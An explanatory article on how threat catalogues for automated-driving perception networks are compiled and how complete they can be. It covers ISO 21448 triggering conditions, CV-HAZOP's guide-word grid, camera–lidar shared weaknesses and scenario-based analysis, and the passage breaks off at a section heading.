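# Catalogues of natural and adversarial threats to perception networks in automated driving: how they are compiled and how complete they can be

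## What a threat catalogue is and where it is used

Automated vehicles rely on *perception networks* to turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into a description of the road scene. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. A *threat* is any condition, natural or intentional, that can make a perception network err. Examples include low sun, fog, spray from a lorry, a cyclist half hidden behind a parked van, and a stop sign altered with stickers. Safety engineers collect threats in *catalogues*, structured lists that they go through entry by entry when looking for ways a vehicle could hurt someone.

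### Why nobody can test every input

A camera produces a grid of numbers many times a second, with one brightness value per pixel. The perception network turns each grid into a list of objects and their positions, such as a pedestrian or a car 30 metres ahead. Other software uses that list to choose speed and steering. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping all depend on perception output. So do the checks on whether the vehicle is still inside its *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which its makers designed it to drive.

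A small greyscale image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, has 307,200 pixels. Each pixel can have 256 values, so there are 256^307,200 possible images, or about 10^739,811. A computer checking a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. Colour and video make the number of possibilities even larger.

Almost all of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can write down a rule that separates the images a road can produce from the rest. A good result on one image also doesn't guarantee a good result on a similar one, because slight variations of the input can change a network's output significantly (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, *What's Really Different with AI?*, 2025). Engineers therefore reason about kinds of image, such as "facing low sun" or "pedestrian partly behind a van", and test samples of each kind. A catalogue lists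 the kinds worth worrying about, so its value depends on whether somebody thought of the right ones.

### From low sun to a collision

Suppose a car is driving west late on a winter afternoon, just after rain. The sun is low, and the wet asphalt reflects it into the camera. A pedestrian in a grey coat is crossing the road. In the image she is barely darker than the glare around her, and the detector, which does poorly on low-contrast pedestrians, misses her. The planning software treats the road as empty, so the car does not brake and hits her.

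In this example, the hardware and software worked as designed. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such cases the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which is the subject of the standard ISO 21448. ISO (2022) defines each step in the sequence separately. The low sun on the wet road is the *triggering condition*, the specific condition of the scenario that sets off the system's reaction. The detector's weakness with low-contrast pedestrians is the *functional insufficiency*, a weakness of specification or performance that is present without any fault. Together they cause the detector to miss the pedestrian, and this wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, which fails to brake. The term *hazard* applies only at this stage, to a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. The *harm* is the pedestrian's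 injury. ISO lists two factors that contribute to a hazard leading to harm: a scenario in which the hazard can hurt somebody, and the failure of the people involved to bring the situation under control.

Neurohr (2023), in slides for the German Aerospace Center titled *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, places the same chain on a time axis. The insufficiency is present from design time, and the triggering condition activates it at run time. A car with the weakness can therefore drive through a whole summer of overhead sun without an incident.

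Treating the links separately helps engineers see where they can break the chain. They can retrain the detector, add a radar that glare does not affect, or forbid the function in such light. It also shows that different threats can cause the same error and that one threat can cause several errors. Fog, darkness and a parked van can all lead to the same missed pedestrian, and low sun can hide a lane marking or a red light as well as a pedestrian. The list of threats will be longer than the list of hazards for one vehicle function, which may fit on a page.

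Authors use the word "hazard" for different links in the chain from threat to vehicle behaviour. In ISO 21448, a hazard arises from what the vehicle does. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* uses "visual hazards" for the entries in CV-HAZOP, a well-known computer vision checklist built by researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology, although these entries describe difficult scene and sensor conditions. Such a visual hazard is a threat, and if it sets off an insufficiency in a particular vehicle, it is a triggering condition. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger also give the misdetection of obstacles as an example of a hazard, but this is the network's wrong output, which comes between the threat and the vehicle's behaviour. Below, "hazard" always has the ISO meaning.

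### Which standard calls for which list

The oldest relevant list covers faults and comes from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) starts from malfunctions of the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, identifies what the vehicle might do as a result, and derives safety goals. The method assumes that the function is safe when everything works as intended. That assumption fails for a perception network, as the low-sun collision shows.

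Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a case where the difference matters. Some cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, which the car identifies from its perception output. The team examined what happens if this function switches on by mistake. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the mistake fell into the lowest class under ISO 26262, which carries no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same function had a hazard that could cause severe injuries and called for an assessment of the remaining risk, which a team with only the ISO 26262 list would have skipped.

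Like ISO 26262, ISO 21448 calls for hazards to be identified, but it also calls for an analysis of potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions, which ISO 26262 does not. Catalogues of natural threats are used mostly in this analysis. The standard's predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), recommends working both from known weaknesses of a component to the scenarios that would expose them and from known environmental conditions to the weaknesses they might expose. For example, an engineer who knows that a detector needs contrast would consider low sun, fog and grey coats. If she started from low sun instead, she would consider the detector and perhaps also the lane camera, which nobody had suspected.

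ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and refers attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) describes that standard as a framework for managing cybersecurity risk; its list of threats comes from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Both lists can omit some attacks unless somebody checks. For example, someone who puts stickers on a stop sign never touches the vehicle or its software, so a security team may regard the case as a perception problem, while the SOTIF team regards it as an attack.

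ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that contain trained models. It covers the range of inputs a model must handle, the safety analysis of its datasets and the safety analysis of the model itself. Hazard analysis is outside its scope and is left to the vehicle-level standards. A threat catalogue is useful in all three areas that the document covers. For example, the entry "low sun on a wet road" can become a requirement that the training and test data contain a certain number of images of pedestrians in those conditions.

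UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets criteria for judging a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. According to UL's description of the first edition, the standard requires a log of hazards but accepts any reasonable way of compiling it. The standard also contains long lists of topics that the safety case should address. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls these lists non-exhaustive and says design teams should add whatever their own vehicle and ODD require. The standard covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves most of information security to a separate plan.

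### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 has a simple scheme for considering what a threat catalogue may be missing. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are safe for the vehicle and whether its developers know about them. The 2019 edition numbers the four resulting groups as follows.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

At the start of development, Areas 2 and 3 may both be too large. When someone discovers that low sun on a wet road hides pedestrians, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 when the team improves the detector or restricts the function in such light. The goal is to argue that Areas 2 and 3 have become small enough for the residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have dealt with every known threat, to be acceptable. Developers cannot tell when they have found every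 scenario in Area 3, and ISO asks them to shrink that area as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort".

The scheme is a way of thinking and does not measure anything. It also classifies whole scenarios, while a catalogue lists individual conditions, so its categories do not correspond directly to catalogue entries. Low sun may be harmless on a dry road, and a wet road may be harmless at noon, but a team can list both conditions and still know nothing about the scenario that combines them.

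The 2019 edition gives an example list of scenario factors under eight headings, including climate, time of day, road shape, road condition and nearby vehicles, with between 4 and 17 items under each. Even choosing only one item per heading gives about 22 million combinations. ISO notes that the list is still not comprehensive and names local driving customs and infrastructure as further things to consider. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) also describes the factor list in the current standard as non-exhaustive, a starting point without a concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

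Low sun illustrates the limits of such a list. The example list has items for fine weather, early morning, evening and wet roads, but none for the sun's height or the car's direction. Elsewhere in the same document, ISO gives a rising sun in front of the vehicle as an example of something that can affect a camera. ISO evidently knew about the threat, but the list alone would not lead a reader straight to it.

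### What an entry contains

A useful entry records where in the scene or sensor a condition arises, what the condition is, what it does to the data, what wrong output the network may then produce, and what hazard could follow. A name alone, such as "glare", is of little use to an engineer. The table fills in these fields for low sun and for an example that ISO mentions in the 2019 edition, a picture of a running child that is put on the road surface in some places to make drivers slow down.

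| Field | Low sun on a wet road | Picture of a child on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Light source and road surface ahead of the camera | Road surface |
| Condition | Sun near the horizon in the direction of travel; water reflects it | Flat drawing that looks upright to an approaching driver |
| Effect on the data | Large areas saturate; people contrast little with the background | The outline of a child appears where nothing is standing |
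| Effect on the output | Pedestrian missing | Pedestrian reported who does not exist |
| Possible hazard | No braking for a pedestrian | Braking for nothing, with traffic close behind |

The two middle effects are the most useful because they turn a word into a claim that someone can check, by measuring contrast in recorded images or by counting missed pedestrians. They also help identify remedies. For the painted child, ISO suggests analysing how the image moves as the car approaches, or using a radar, which would detect no solid object there.

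An entry is a conjecture until someone has checked it. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can set off the reaction in question. Most entries in a general catalogue have this status, because their authors were not examining a particular vehicle. The same low sun may blind one camera but barely affect another that has a better sensor and a different position behind the windscreen.

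Entries also differ in how much they cover. One team may list "rain" as a single entry, while another lists drops on the lens, streaks in the air, spray from lorries and reflections on the road separately. The second catalogue is longer and probably more helpful, but it may cover the same threats, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how complete a catalogue is.

### Three meanings of "complete"

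People who call a catalogue complete may mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

*Analysis completeness* means that the team examined every cell of its analysis model. If the model has 50 parameters of light, scene and sensor, and the team asks seven questions about each, such as what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none of it, the analysis is complete once the team has considered all 350 cells. Anyone can verify this from the records. However, analysis completeness covers only what the model includes. None of the 22 million combinations in the ISO example list records that the car is facing the sun, so a team could work through all of them, achieve analysis completeness and still miss that condition.

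*Domain completeness* means that the catalogue contains every threat in the ODD. Most people understand "complete" this way, but nobody can demonstrate it for an open road, since that would require a second, perfect list for comparison. Nolte and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limits of human knowledge, since developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet. Adee and colleagues add that the surroundings change, so new triggering conditions may appear even if the original set was sufficient. For example, a list that was complete in this sense before electric scooters arrived on city streets would have become incomplete once they did.

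*Encounter completeness* means that the next threat a vehicle meets is unlikely to be an unlisted one. It depends on the combined frequency of the missing threats. If a catalogue lacks a thousand conditions, each making up one in a million encounters with a threat, the chance that the next encounter is with an unlisted threat is one in a thousand. If another catalogue lacks only one condition, but that condition makes up five per cent of encounters, it is much closer to domain completeness, yet the next threat is fifty times as likely to be unlisted.

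In the 2019 edition, ISO makes a related distinction between validation targets. A team working from a list of known triggers should aim to cover everything on it. Searching for unlisted triggers requires a statistical target, with enough data to support the hypothesis that such triggers pose no unreasonable risk, and even full coverage of a list does not provide that evidence.

Encounter completeness is the closest of the three meanings to what a passenger would want to know, and driving data can in principle support an estimate of it. But the estimate weighs every encounter equally, so a rare threat that kills counts no more than an equally rare one that causes a slight jolt. It is also an average over a fleet. ISO gives the example of a particular structure that always makes an emergency braking system brake too hard. Few cars may ever pass it, but someone who drives under it on the way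 to work is certain to experience the hard braking, and ISO treats such a case as potentially unacceptable however low the fleet average. An estimate from ordinary driving also assumes that threats turn up by chance, whereas an attacker who has read the catalogue can choose one that is not in it.

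## Entries derived by experts from a model of light, scene and sensor

A team can achieve analysis completeness only if it has a model with a fixed number of cells to work through. The computer vision checklist CV-HAZOP is based on such a model, which starts from physics rather than from accidents or recorded drives. Light leaves a source, travels through air, reflects off objects, enters a lens and is converted to numbers, and something can degrade the image at every stage.

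### Where information gets lost

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Engineers choose a pipe on a plant's diagram and a property of whatever flows through it, then combine that property with short *guide words*. For example, when they combine "less" with "flow", they ask what would happen if too little liquid came through, and what could cause it.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They preferred HAZOP to two other standard methods, failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, because analysts can use it even if they start out knowing little about a system, and because the guide words give them ideas. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system and the ways each can fail. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident, such as the car hitting the vehicle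 in front, and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it.

In their model, information takes the place of the liquid. The scene initially holds all the information a viewer would need to interpret it. Light carries part of that information to the camera, and each interaction between light and scene distorts or removes some of it. The sensor loses more when it turns light into digital data, and the software can lose more through errors such as rounding. A visual hazard is any circumstance that causes such a loss.

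The team drew this model from several fields. Information theory describes how a message picks up noise on its way from sender to receiver. The sampling theorem limits what survives when a continuous signal is converted to a row of numbers. Graphics software uses the rendering equation to calculate how a scene would look to a virtual camera. The equation is useful here because anything a programmer must specify to draw a realistic image can also differ from expectation in a real one.

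Zendel and colleagues divided the path of the light into seven *locations*. The examples from the road are illustrations.

| Location | What it covers | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Sun, lamps, headlights | Oncoming car on full beam |
| Medium | Whatever the light passes through | Fog |
| Object | One thing in the scene | Matt black car |
| Objects | Relations between several things | Pedestrian behind a parked van |
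| Observer optomechanics | Lens, aperture and other optical parts | Scratched lens |
| Observer electronics | Image sensor and first processing steps | Exposure too short at dusk |
| Algorithm | Software that interprets the image | Rounding error in a distance |

"Objects" has its own row because light often bounces off several objects before it reaches the camera, and some difficulties arise only when there is more than one object. For example, a pedestrian who is easy to see in the open can be hidden behind a van.

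The catalogue lists each threat under the location where it first arises, because every threat ends up as a wrong output of the algorithm and could otherwise be filed there. Fog therefore belongs to the medium, although it also affects the image and the list of detected objects. The assigned location is also where an engineer should measure the threat.

### Filling 884 cells

Each location has *parameters*, the properties that describe its state. The medium has five: its transparency, its spectrum (roughly, its colour), its texture (such as waves on water), wave properties such as polarisation, and the particles in it. The seven locations have 52 parameters in total.

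The team combined these with 17 guide words, seven of which come from ordinary HAZOP practice. The other ten deal with space and time, which matter more for images than for the process plants HAZOP was developed for.

| Guide word | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light |
| More | The light is bluer than expected |
| Less | The medium is thinner than expected |
| As well as | Two lamps light the same object |
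| Part of | One object hides part of another |
| Reverse | A light source throws a shadow |
| Other than | A lamp gives a different pattern of light |
| Where else | Light comes from an unexpected direction |
| Spatial periodic | A lamp projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial aperiodic | An object has a random texture |
| Close / remote | Distant objects look too small |
| In front of / behind | One object hides another completely |
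| Early / late | The iris opens too soon |
| Before / after | The flash fires once the exposure is over |
| Faster / slower | An object moves faster than expected |
| Temporal periodic | A lamp flickers at 50 hertz |
| Temporal aperiodic | A lamp cuts out at random moments |

Multiplying 52 parameters by 17 guide words gives 884 cells. For each cell, a contributor tried to find at least one meaning, worked out its direct consequences, and asked whether these could make the system perform worse. Several people worked on the same cells in parallel, then compared and merged their results. At least three of the four authors worked on every location, with help from experts at Siemens, in Heidelberg and at a Fraunhofer institute. The work, including meetings, took a year.

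It produced 947 entries, which is more than the number of cells because one cell can have several meanings. Other cells stayed empty. For example, "close" and "remote" make no sense for the camera's electronics, and the guide words about time fit the lens and the medium poorly.

A cell counted as meaningful if even one contributor found an interpretation for it. This rule favours a long list, which is reasonable for a general catalogue because users can delete an irrelevant entry more easily than they can think of a missing one. Some of the 947 entries may therefore have occurred to only one person. Knowing how often contributors found the same entry independently would help estimate how many entries they all missed.

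### Five cells worked through

Zendel and colleagues, for example, apply the guide word "more" to the parameter "intensity" of a light source and interpret the result as a source that shines more strongly than expected. Too much light enters the scene and overexposes the objects it falls on. An engineer working on a car would extend this entry to low sun that saturates a patch of road in the image and hides a pedestrian.

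Low sun appears again under "where else", which covers light from an unexpected direction. Unlike ISO's example list, this grid requires an analyst to consider the direction of light routinely.

Applying the guide word "faster" to the particles in the medium takes more imagination. An analyst might picture a gust driving snow across the road at 10 metres per second. If the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, each flake travels 10 centimetres in that time, so a flake 5 millimetres wide leaves a streak twenty times as long as it is wide. The image fills with thin bright lines, which break up the outlines of people. A lane detector may also accept some of the lines as markings, and the car could then steer along a false marking. A team with only the word "snow" on its list would probably think of poor visibility and a white road, and might test only on calm days.

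Combining the positions of objects with "spatial periodic" gives objects in a regular row, such as the posts of a railing. These can mislead stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side and calculates distance from how far an object shifts between their images. The distance is the focal length (in pixels) times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and the railing is 15 metres away, each post shifts by 20 pixels. Posts 15 centimetres apart appear 10 pixels apart in the image. Because the posts look alike, software can pair a post in the left image with its neighbour in the right one without any visible sign of a mismatch. It then finds a shift of 10 or 30 pixels and places the railing at 30 or 10 metres.

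The entry that combines the reflectance of objects with "close" describes a reflecting object that is nearer to the camera than expected. Its reflections are large, and the software may mistake the mirrored scene for a real one. For example, the polished side of a coach in the next lane could reflect a cyclist on the opposite pavement, and the car might brake for the reflection with traffic close behind.

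The last example applies the guide word "where else" to the aperture, the opening that admits light into the camera. Reflections between the lens elements can project the aperture's outline onto the sensor. This produces a pale shape in the picture, which the software may mistake for an object.

A group that included the right experts might have listed these without the grid, since a specialist in stereo vision knows about railings and an optical engineer knows about ghost images. With the grid, analysts have to look beyond their own specialities and beyond rain, fog and darkness. Zendel and colleagues report that even the guide words about time, which fit the medium badly, led analysts to interpretations that would have been hard to find otherwise. They made this judgement after spending a year on the method, and they did not have a second group work without guide words, so nobody knows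 how much the grid helps.

The grid also doesn't determine what analysts enter in its cells. For fast particles, one analyst may enter wind-driven snow and another "not meaningful". Either entry fills the cell, so the two analyses are recorded as equally complete.

### Cutting the list to one task

No team needs all 947 entries. A team first writes down what its software should do and under which conditions it should work. For each entry, it then checks whether the circumstances described can occur and whether the resulting difficulty matters for the task, and it rewords the entry if it is too general. It can also add its own entries, and a later team with a similar task can start from the shortened list.

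Zendel and colleagues tried deriving entries from such a model for stereo vision. The task was to calculate a distance for every pixel using two fixed cameras, indoors or on the road, including in snow, fog and rain. Six computer vision experts, some of them new to the list, sorted the entries.

| Decision | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 289 | 31% |
| Not applicable | 552 | 58% |
| Undecidable from the test data | 106 | 11% |

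About a fifth of the relevant entries were reworded to make them more specific. The shortened list of 289 conditions can then be used to measure the coverage of test data. For example, a dataset with examples of 200 conditions covers 69 per cent of the list, and each missing entry roughly describes an image that should be added. KITTI, a well-known collection of street scenes, contained examples of 76 of the conditions.

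The undecidable entries could not be settled from the pictures alone. To know whether an exposure was shorter than intended, for example, one has to know what the camera's settings should have been. A carmaker has records of these settings for its own cameras and could decide many of these cases.

The 552 discarded entries need more caution. To keep the trial small, the team considered only grey images, assumed that both cameras opened and closed their shutters at the same moment, and ignored all earlier frames. Those assumptions exclude threats that involve colour, badly synchronised cameras or changes between frames, all of which a car with colour video faces. The team says that a serious evaluation of stereo vision should revisit these simplifications. A carmaker that copied the list of 289 entries would omit the same threats, and its coverage figure would be no lower, because coverage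 is measured only against the threats on the list.

### Adding a laser to the model

Many developers add lidar to cameras, hoping that one sensor will work when the other fails. A lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses and assembles them into a cloud of points. Lidar and cameras both rely on light, so they may share weaknesses. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extends the camera model to find these shared weaknesses.

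The extension to lidar needed only two changes. The first was a new location, the *emitter*, because a lidar has its own light source. Projectors and lasers moved to the emitter, while the sun and street lamps stayed under light sources. The second was to add two parameters to the receiver for *registration*, the step that fits single distance measurements together. Local registration joins the measurements of one sweep, typically using timing signals and angle encoders. Global registration joins several sweeps and usually depends on motion sensors or satellite positioning. The rest of the model stayed the same, so an analyst can go from a camera entry to the matching place in the lidar model and back, except for registration.

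Five experts went through the existing stereo vision list and asked what each entry would mean for a lidar. They produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to a camera entry. The following pairs are among the examples Zendel and colleagues give.

| Condition | Stereo camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Very bright light source | Lit object is overexposed | Sensor saturates and the signal is lost |
| Surface that reflects almost nothing | No texture or shading is visible | No signal comes back |
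| Highly transparent object | Object is invisible | Lidar measures whatever is behind it |
| Object very close to the sensor | Object is out of focus | Object is nearer than the minimum working distance |
| Retro-reflector | Not applicable | Copies of the object appear around it |

A link does not always mean a shared weakness, as the last pair shows. Retro-reflectors, which make road signs and safety vests visible to drivers at night, send light straight back to its source. They can confuse a lidar but cause no listed difficulty for the stereo camera. The figure of 136 is therefore not the number of conditions that defeat both sensors.

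The emitter also produces threats, because beams that are too far apart miss details. Two beams that diverge by 0.4 degrees are 35 centimetres apart at 50 metres, far enough for the horizontal bar of a barrier to fit between them.

Shared weaknesses matter because the case for a second sensor usually relies on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million obstacles. Now suppose that one obstacle in 10,000 is matt black, and that each sensor misses half of these. Even if the misses are independent among black obstacles, both sensors miss a quarter of them, which is one obstacle in 40,000 overall. Joint failure is then about 25 times as frequent as one in a million, although the black obstacles hardly change either sensor's overall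 error rate.

A team can use a catalogue that links camera and lidar entries to look for conditions that degrade both sensors. Zendel and colleagues conclude that developers cannot expect to fix the weaknesses of cameras just by adding lidar, and they found recorded road scenes in which spray or fog had degraded both. Their model does not include radar, which uses radio waves and so has different weaknesses.

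### Other ways of dividing the problem

Guide words can also be applied to a perception network's output. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) apply them to the description of the road scene that the network passes to the driving software. "No" means a pedestrian is missing from the description, and "as well as" means the description includes an object that does not exist. "Other than" covers a pedestrian labelled as street furniture, and "reverse" covers one who is walking towards the car but is described as walking away. Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" because the order in which objects enter the description does not affect its content. They added "intermittent" for an object that appears, vanishes and appears again.

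The fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why timing should have its own guide words. Molloy and McDermid recount that Uber's test vehicle repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road, and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. With each change the software discarded her previous path, so it could not work out where she was going. An analyst working from a list of conditions such as fog, glare and darkness would not find this sequence of errors.

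The York method ties every deviation to a driving scenario, because the same wrong output may be harmless on one road and deadly on another. Each row of its table lists the function, the piece of information, the guide word, the deviation, the hazard, the situation, the consequences, possible causes and any new safety requirement. For cruise control, applying the guide word "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead gives a negative distance, which is physically impossible, so the requirement is to detect and reject such values. Even an example this obvious is worth writing down. An earlier analysis by the same researchers concerned a medical device that had killed two people, partly because it failed to react to impossible values.

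The York method fits well with CV-HAZOP. A team could fill the causes column of the York table with CV-HAZOP's entries about light, scene and sensor. CV-HAZOP stops before the vehicle does anything, so it needs the York table's columns on hazards and consequences. However, the York method has had little practical testing. Its authors were trying it on a small delivery robot in a university building when they published it. They concede that a competent supplier might catch many of the problems anyway, but reply that such malfunctions keep appearing in cars on the road.

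Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the troubles of cameras, lidars and radars by root cause. Their taxonomy has five categories:

- *Hardware* faults are damage, ageing and electrical malfunctions, such as dead pixels or a laser that loses power.
- *Environmental* faults come from outside, such as fog, low sun, mud on the sensor or pulses from another car's lidar.
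- *Calibration* faults are errors in the stored values that describe how a sensor forms its data and where it points.
- *Software* faults arise in the sensor's own embedded programs.
- *Synergistic* faults emerge when several different causes act together.

The team at the Politecnico di Milano uses "fault" more loosely than ISO does and relates its categories to the standards. Hardware, calibration and software faults are faults in the sense of ISO 26262. Environmental ones correspond to the performance limits and triggering conditions of ISO 21448. Synergistic faults often involve both standards, so two departments that each work from one standard could easily overlook them. The category can depend on how a fault arose. Heat that bends the housing causes a hardware fault, while heat that makes the alignment drift over the years causes a calibration fault. An engineer who sees only a shifted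 image would not know which repair is needed.

The synergistic category also addresses a limitation of CV-HAZOP, whose analysts mostly examine one parameter at a time. The guide word "As well as" and the location "Objects" cover some combinations, such as two lamps on one object, but there is no obvious cell for a slightly misaligned camera behind a wet windscreen. But the synergistic category is open-ended, since any two causes might interact, and it gives analysts no procedure for working through the combinations.

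The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) contains large tables of what it calls perception disturbances. The rows list possible causes, grouped by whether they lie in the vehicle and its sensors, the surroundings, or the objects that the car must recognise. They include causes as specific as drifting plant seeds and car-wash wax on the sensor. The columns list the ways a given kind of sensor can go wrong, derived from how that sensor works. For radar, the wanted echo can be too weak, too strong or delayed, and noise or echoes from other things can drown it out.

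Many of the cells rate the effect as small, medium or large. Dense fog has a small effect on radar, while fog has a large effect on lidar. Manhole covers and metal road joints have a large effect on radar because they reflect very differently from the asphalt around them. A team that considered only cameras would be unlikely to list them.

The tables also reduce the number of tests. All the causes marked in one column disturb the sensor through the same mechanism, so the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats them as interchangeable. A team can pick one or more of them to test, provided the tests are at least as severe as anything in the operational design domain. The association prefers this approach to collecting scenarios from traffic data, because recording for longer cannot guarantee that every relevant factor appears, and public recordings often lack information on why a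 sensor erred. It calls the resulting set of scenarios finite and systematically comprehensive, which is analysis completeness in the terms used above. However, in the framework, recorded traffic and accidents also serve as a check for significant omissions, which would be unnecessary if physics alone could rule them out.

### What a network has learned

Apart from the York method, these schemes mostly attribute errors to poor sensor data. The main objection is that a perception network can also err on a good picture. Molloy and McDermid give the examples of a Tesla display that shows the moon as an amber traffic light and another that shows a cloud formation as a crossing lorry. The camera had recorded both well enough, but the network erred because of what it had learned to associate with such shapes, which depends on its training images. Molloy and McDermid add that learned models often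 work poorly on inputs unlike their training data and are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in it.

CV-HAZOP includes the algorithm as a location, so such errors could in principle be entered there. But its model describes a generic algorithm with no training images, and the losses that Zendel and colleagues mention for this stage are of the kind caused by rounding and integration. The six stereo programs on which they tried their list in 2015 matched image patches by hand-written rules. The Milan taxonomy excludes them by definition, because its software faults are limited to those that occur before any neural network receives the data. The Japanese table for cameras does include the problem, in a column headed "Not in learning data", but the analyst must still find out what the data lack.

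The objection also weakens the idea that causes with the same physical mechanism are interchangeable. Fog and spray from lorries may reduce contrast by the same amount, but if a network has trained on thousands of foggy images and hardly any with spray, a good result in fog is little evidence of how it will perform behind a lorry.

Threats derived from the physics of light, scene and sensor apply to every network behind the same sensor, and they remain after a software update. If no light from a pedestrian reaches the camera, for example, no amount of training will let a network find her in the image. Threats that come from learned associations are specific to one network, and retraining may remove some and create others. A list built on physics is therefore a sound base, but it omits many threats, and the ones it omits change with each new version of the software.

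HAZOP specialists have tried to close this gap by extending the grid to cover how a network is developed. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) divides the analysis into three levels. The top level covers the whole machine, including its users, hardware and data connections. The middle level covers the network's life cycle, with separate items for collecting, labelling and preparing data, choosing training settings, and deploying the network. The lowest level covers the inside of the network, layer by layer or in blocks of layers.

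Some guide words take on a new meaning. "Less", for example, now refers to an insufficient amount of data instead of a volume of liquid. The team also introduced new guide words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered. Combining "wrong" with labelling gives mistakes by the people who mark objects in the training images. These mistakes lower accuracy, and one remedy is to check the labels. Inside the network, a badly chosen pooling layer, which condenses the image into fewer values, may discard details that later layers need.

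With these items, a team that uses HAZOP can at least examine the origin of learned errors systematically. There is little evidence that the method works. Qi and colleagues demonstrated it on an underwater vehicle finding its dock, a setting with far less variety of objects than a city street. They also had difficulty connecting the levels. They suggest looking for the same guide word on two levels, which they admit works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. They also suggest a network of probabilities, for which they supplied illustrative numbers.

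For a car, applying the guide word "less" to data collection would yield the entry "too few images", and someone would then have to specify what the images should show. CV-HAZOP can suggest low sun, railings and polished coaches, and a team can count how often each appears in its training set. It helps much less with a man kneeling at the kerb to tie his shoe. The camera captures him clearly, but the training set may contain no similar example. An analyst needs to know what people do on streets to think of this case.

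## Entries derived by experts from driving scenes

Analysts who start from a driving scene rather than a sensor are more likely to think of cases such as a man kneeling at the kerb to tie his shoe. They look at what is happening on one stretch of road, ask what the car could do wrong there, and work back to possible causes. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Zhu (2025) presents a fixed procedure for doing this, Scenario-based Hazard and Fault Analysis (SHFA), which she developed at TU Dortmund in cooperation with Volkswagen. It produces a list of what she calls difficult environmental conditions, which are close to the triggering conditions of ISO 21448. Many of them can make a perception network err, but others, such as a gust of wind, affect only the steering.

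### From a scene to a matrix

SHFA has three steps. Analysts first write down the car's intended manoeuvres, such as following its lane or slowing down, and divide the scene into phases wherever these manoeuvres change. For each phase, they use a six-layer model to list everything that could matter to the car. The examples come from Zhu's catalogue.

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Road network and traffic guidance | Two traffic lights close together |
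| Roadside structures | Tree used as a landmark that has lost its leaves |
| Temporary modifications | Yellow lane markings left over from roadworks |
| Moving objects | Lorry lowering its loading platform into the lane |
| Environmental conditions | Street lamps reflected in a wet road |
| Digital information | Unstable mobile network |

In the second step, analysts apply guide words from HAZOP to the car's manoeuvres rather than to light or sensors. For example, applying "too little" to "follow lane" gives a car that drifts out of its lane. "Falsified" gives a different manoeuvre from the intended one, such as stopping instead of driving on. A look-up table lists the combinations that make sense, so that two teams don't interpret the same guide word differently. The analysts then discard any manoeuvre that is impossible or harmless at this spot.

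In the third step, the analysts draw up a matrix for each hazardous manoeuvre that remains. Its rows are the elements of the scene, and its columns are five stages of the driving function: access to information such as maps, reception by the sensors, processing of the sensor data, planning and action. For each cell, they ask whether the element's presence, absence or appearance could disturb that stage and make the car perform the hazardous manoeuvre. They may change details of the scene, for example by dressing a cyclist in grey, but not the course of events. If the cyclist swerved, the car's intended manoeuvre would change.

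Every entry found this way comes with a scene, a weak function and a hazardous manoeuvre attached. CV-HAZOP's entries lack the last of these.

### A cyclist at the edge of the lane

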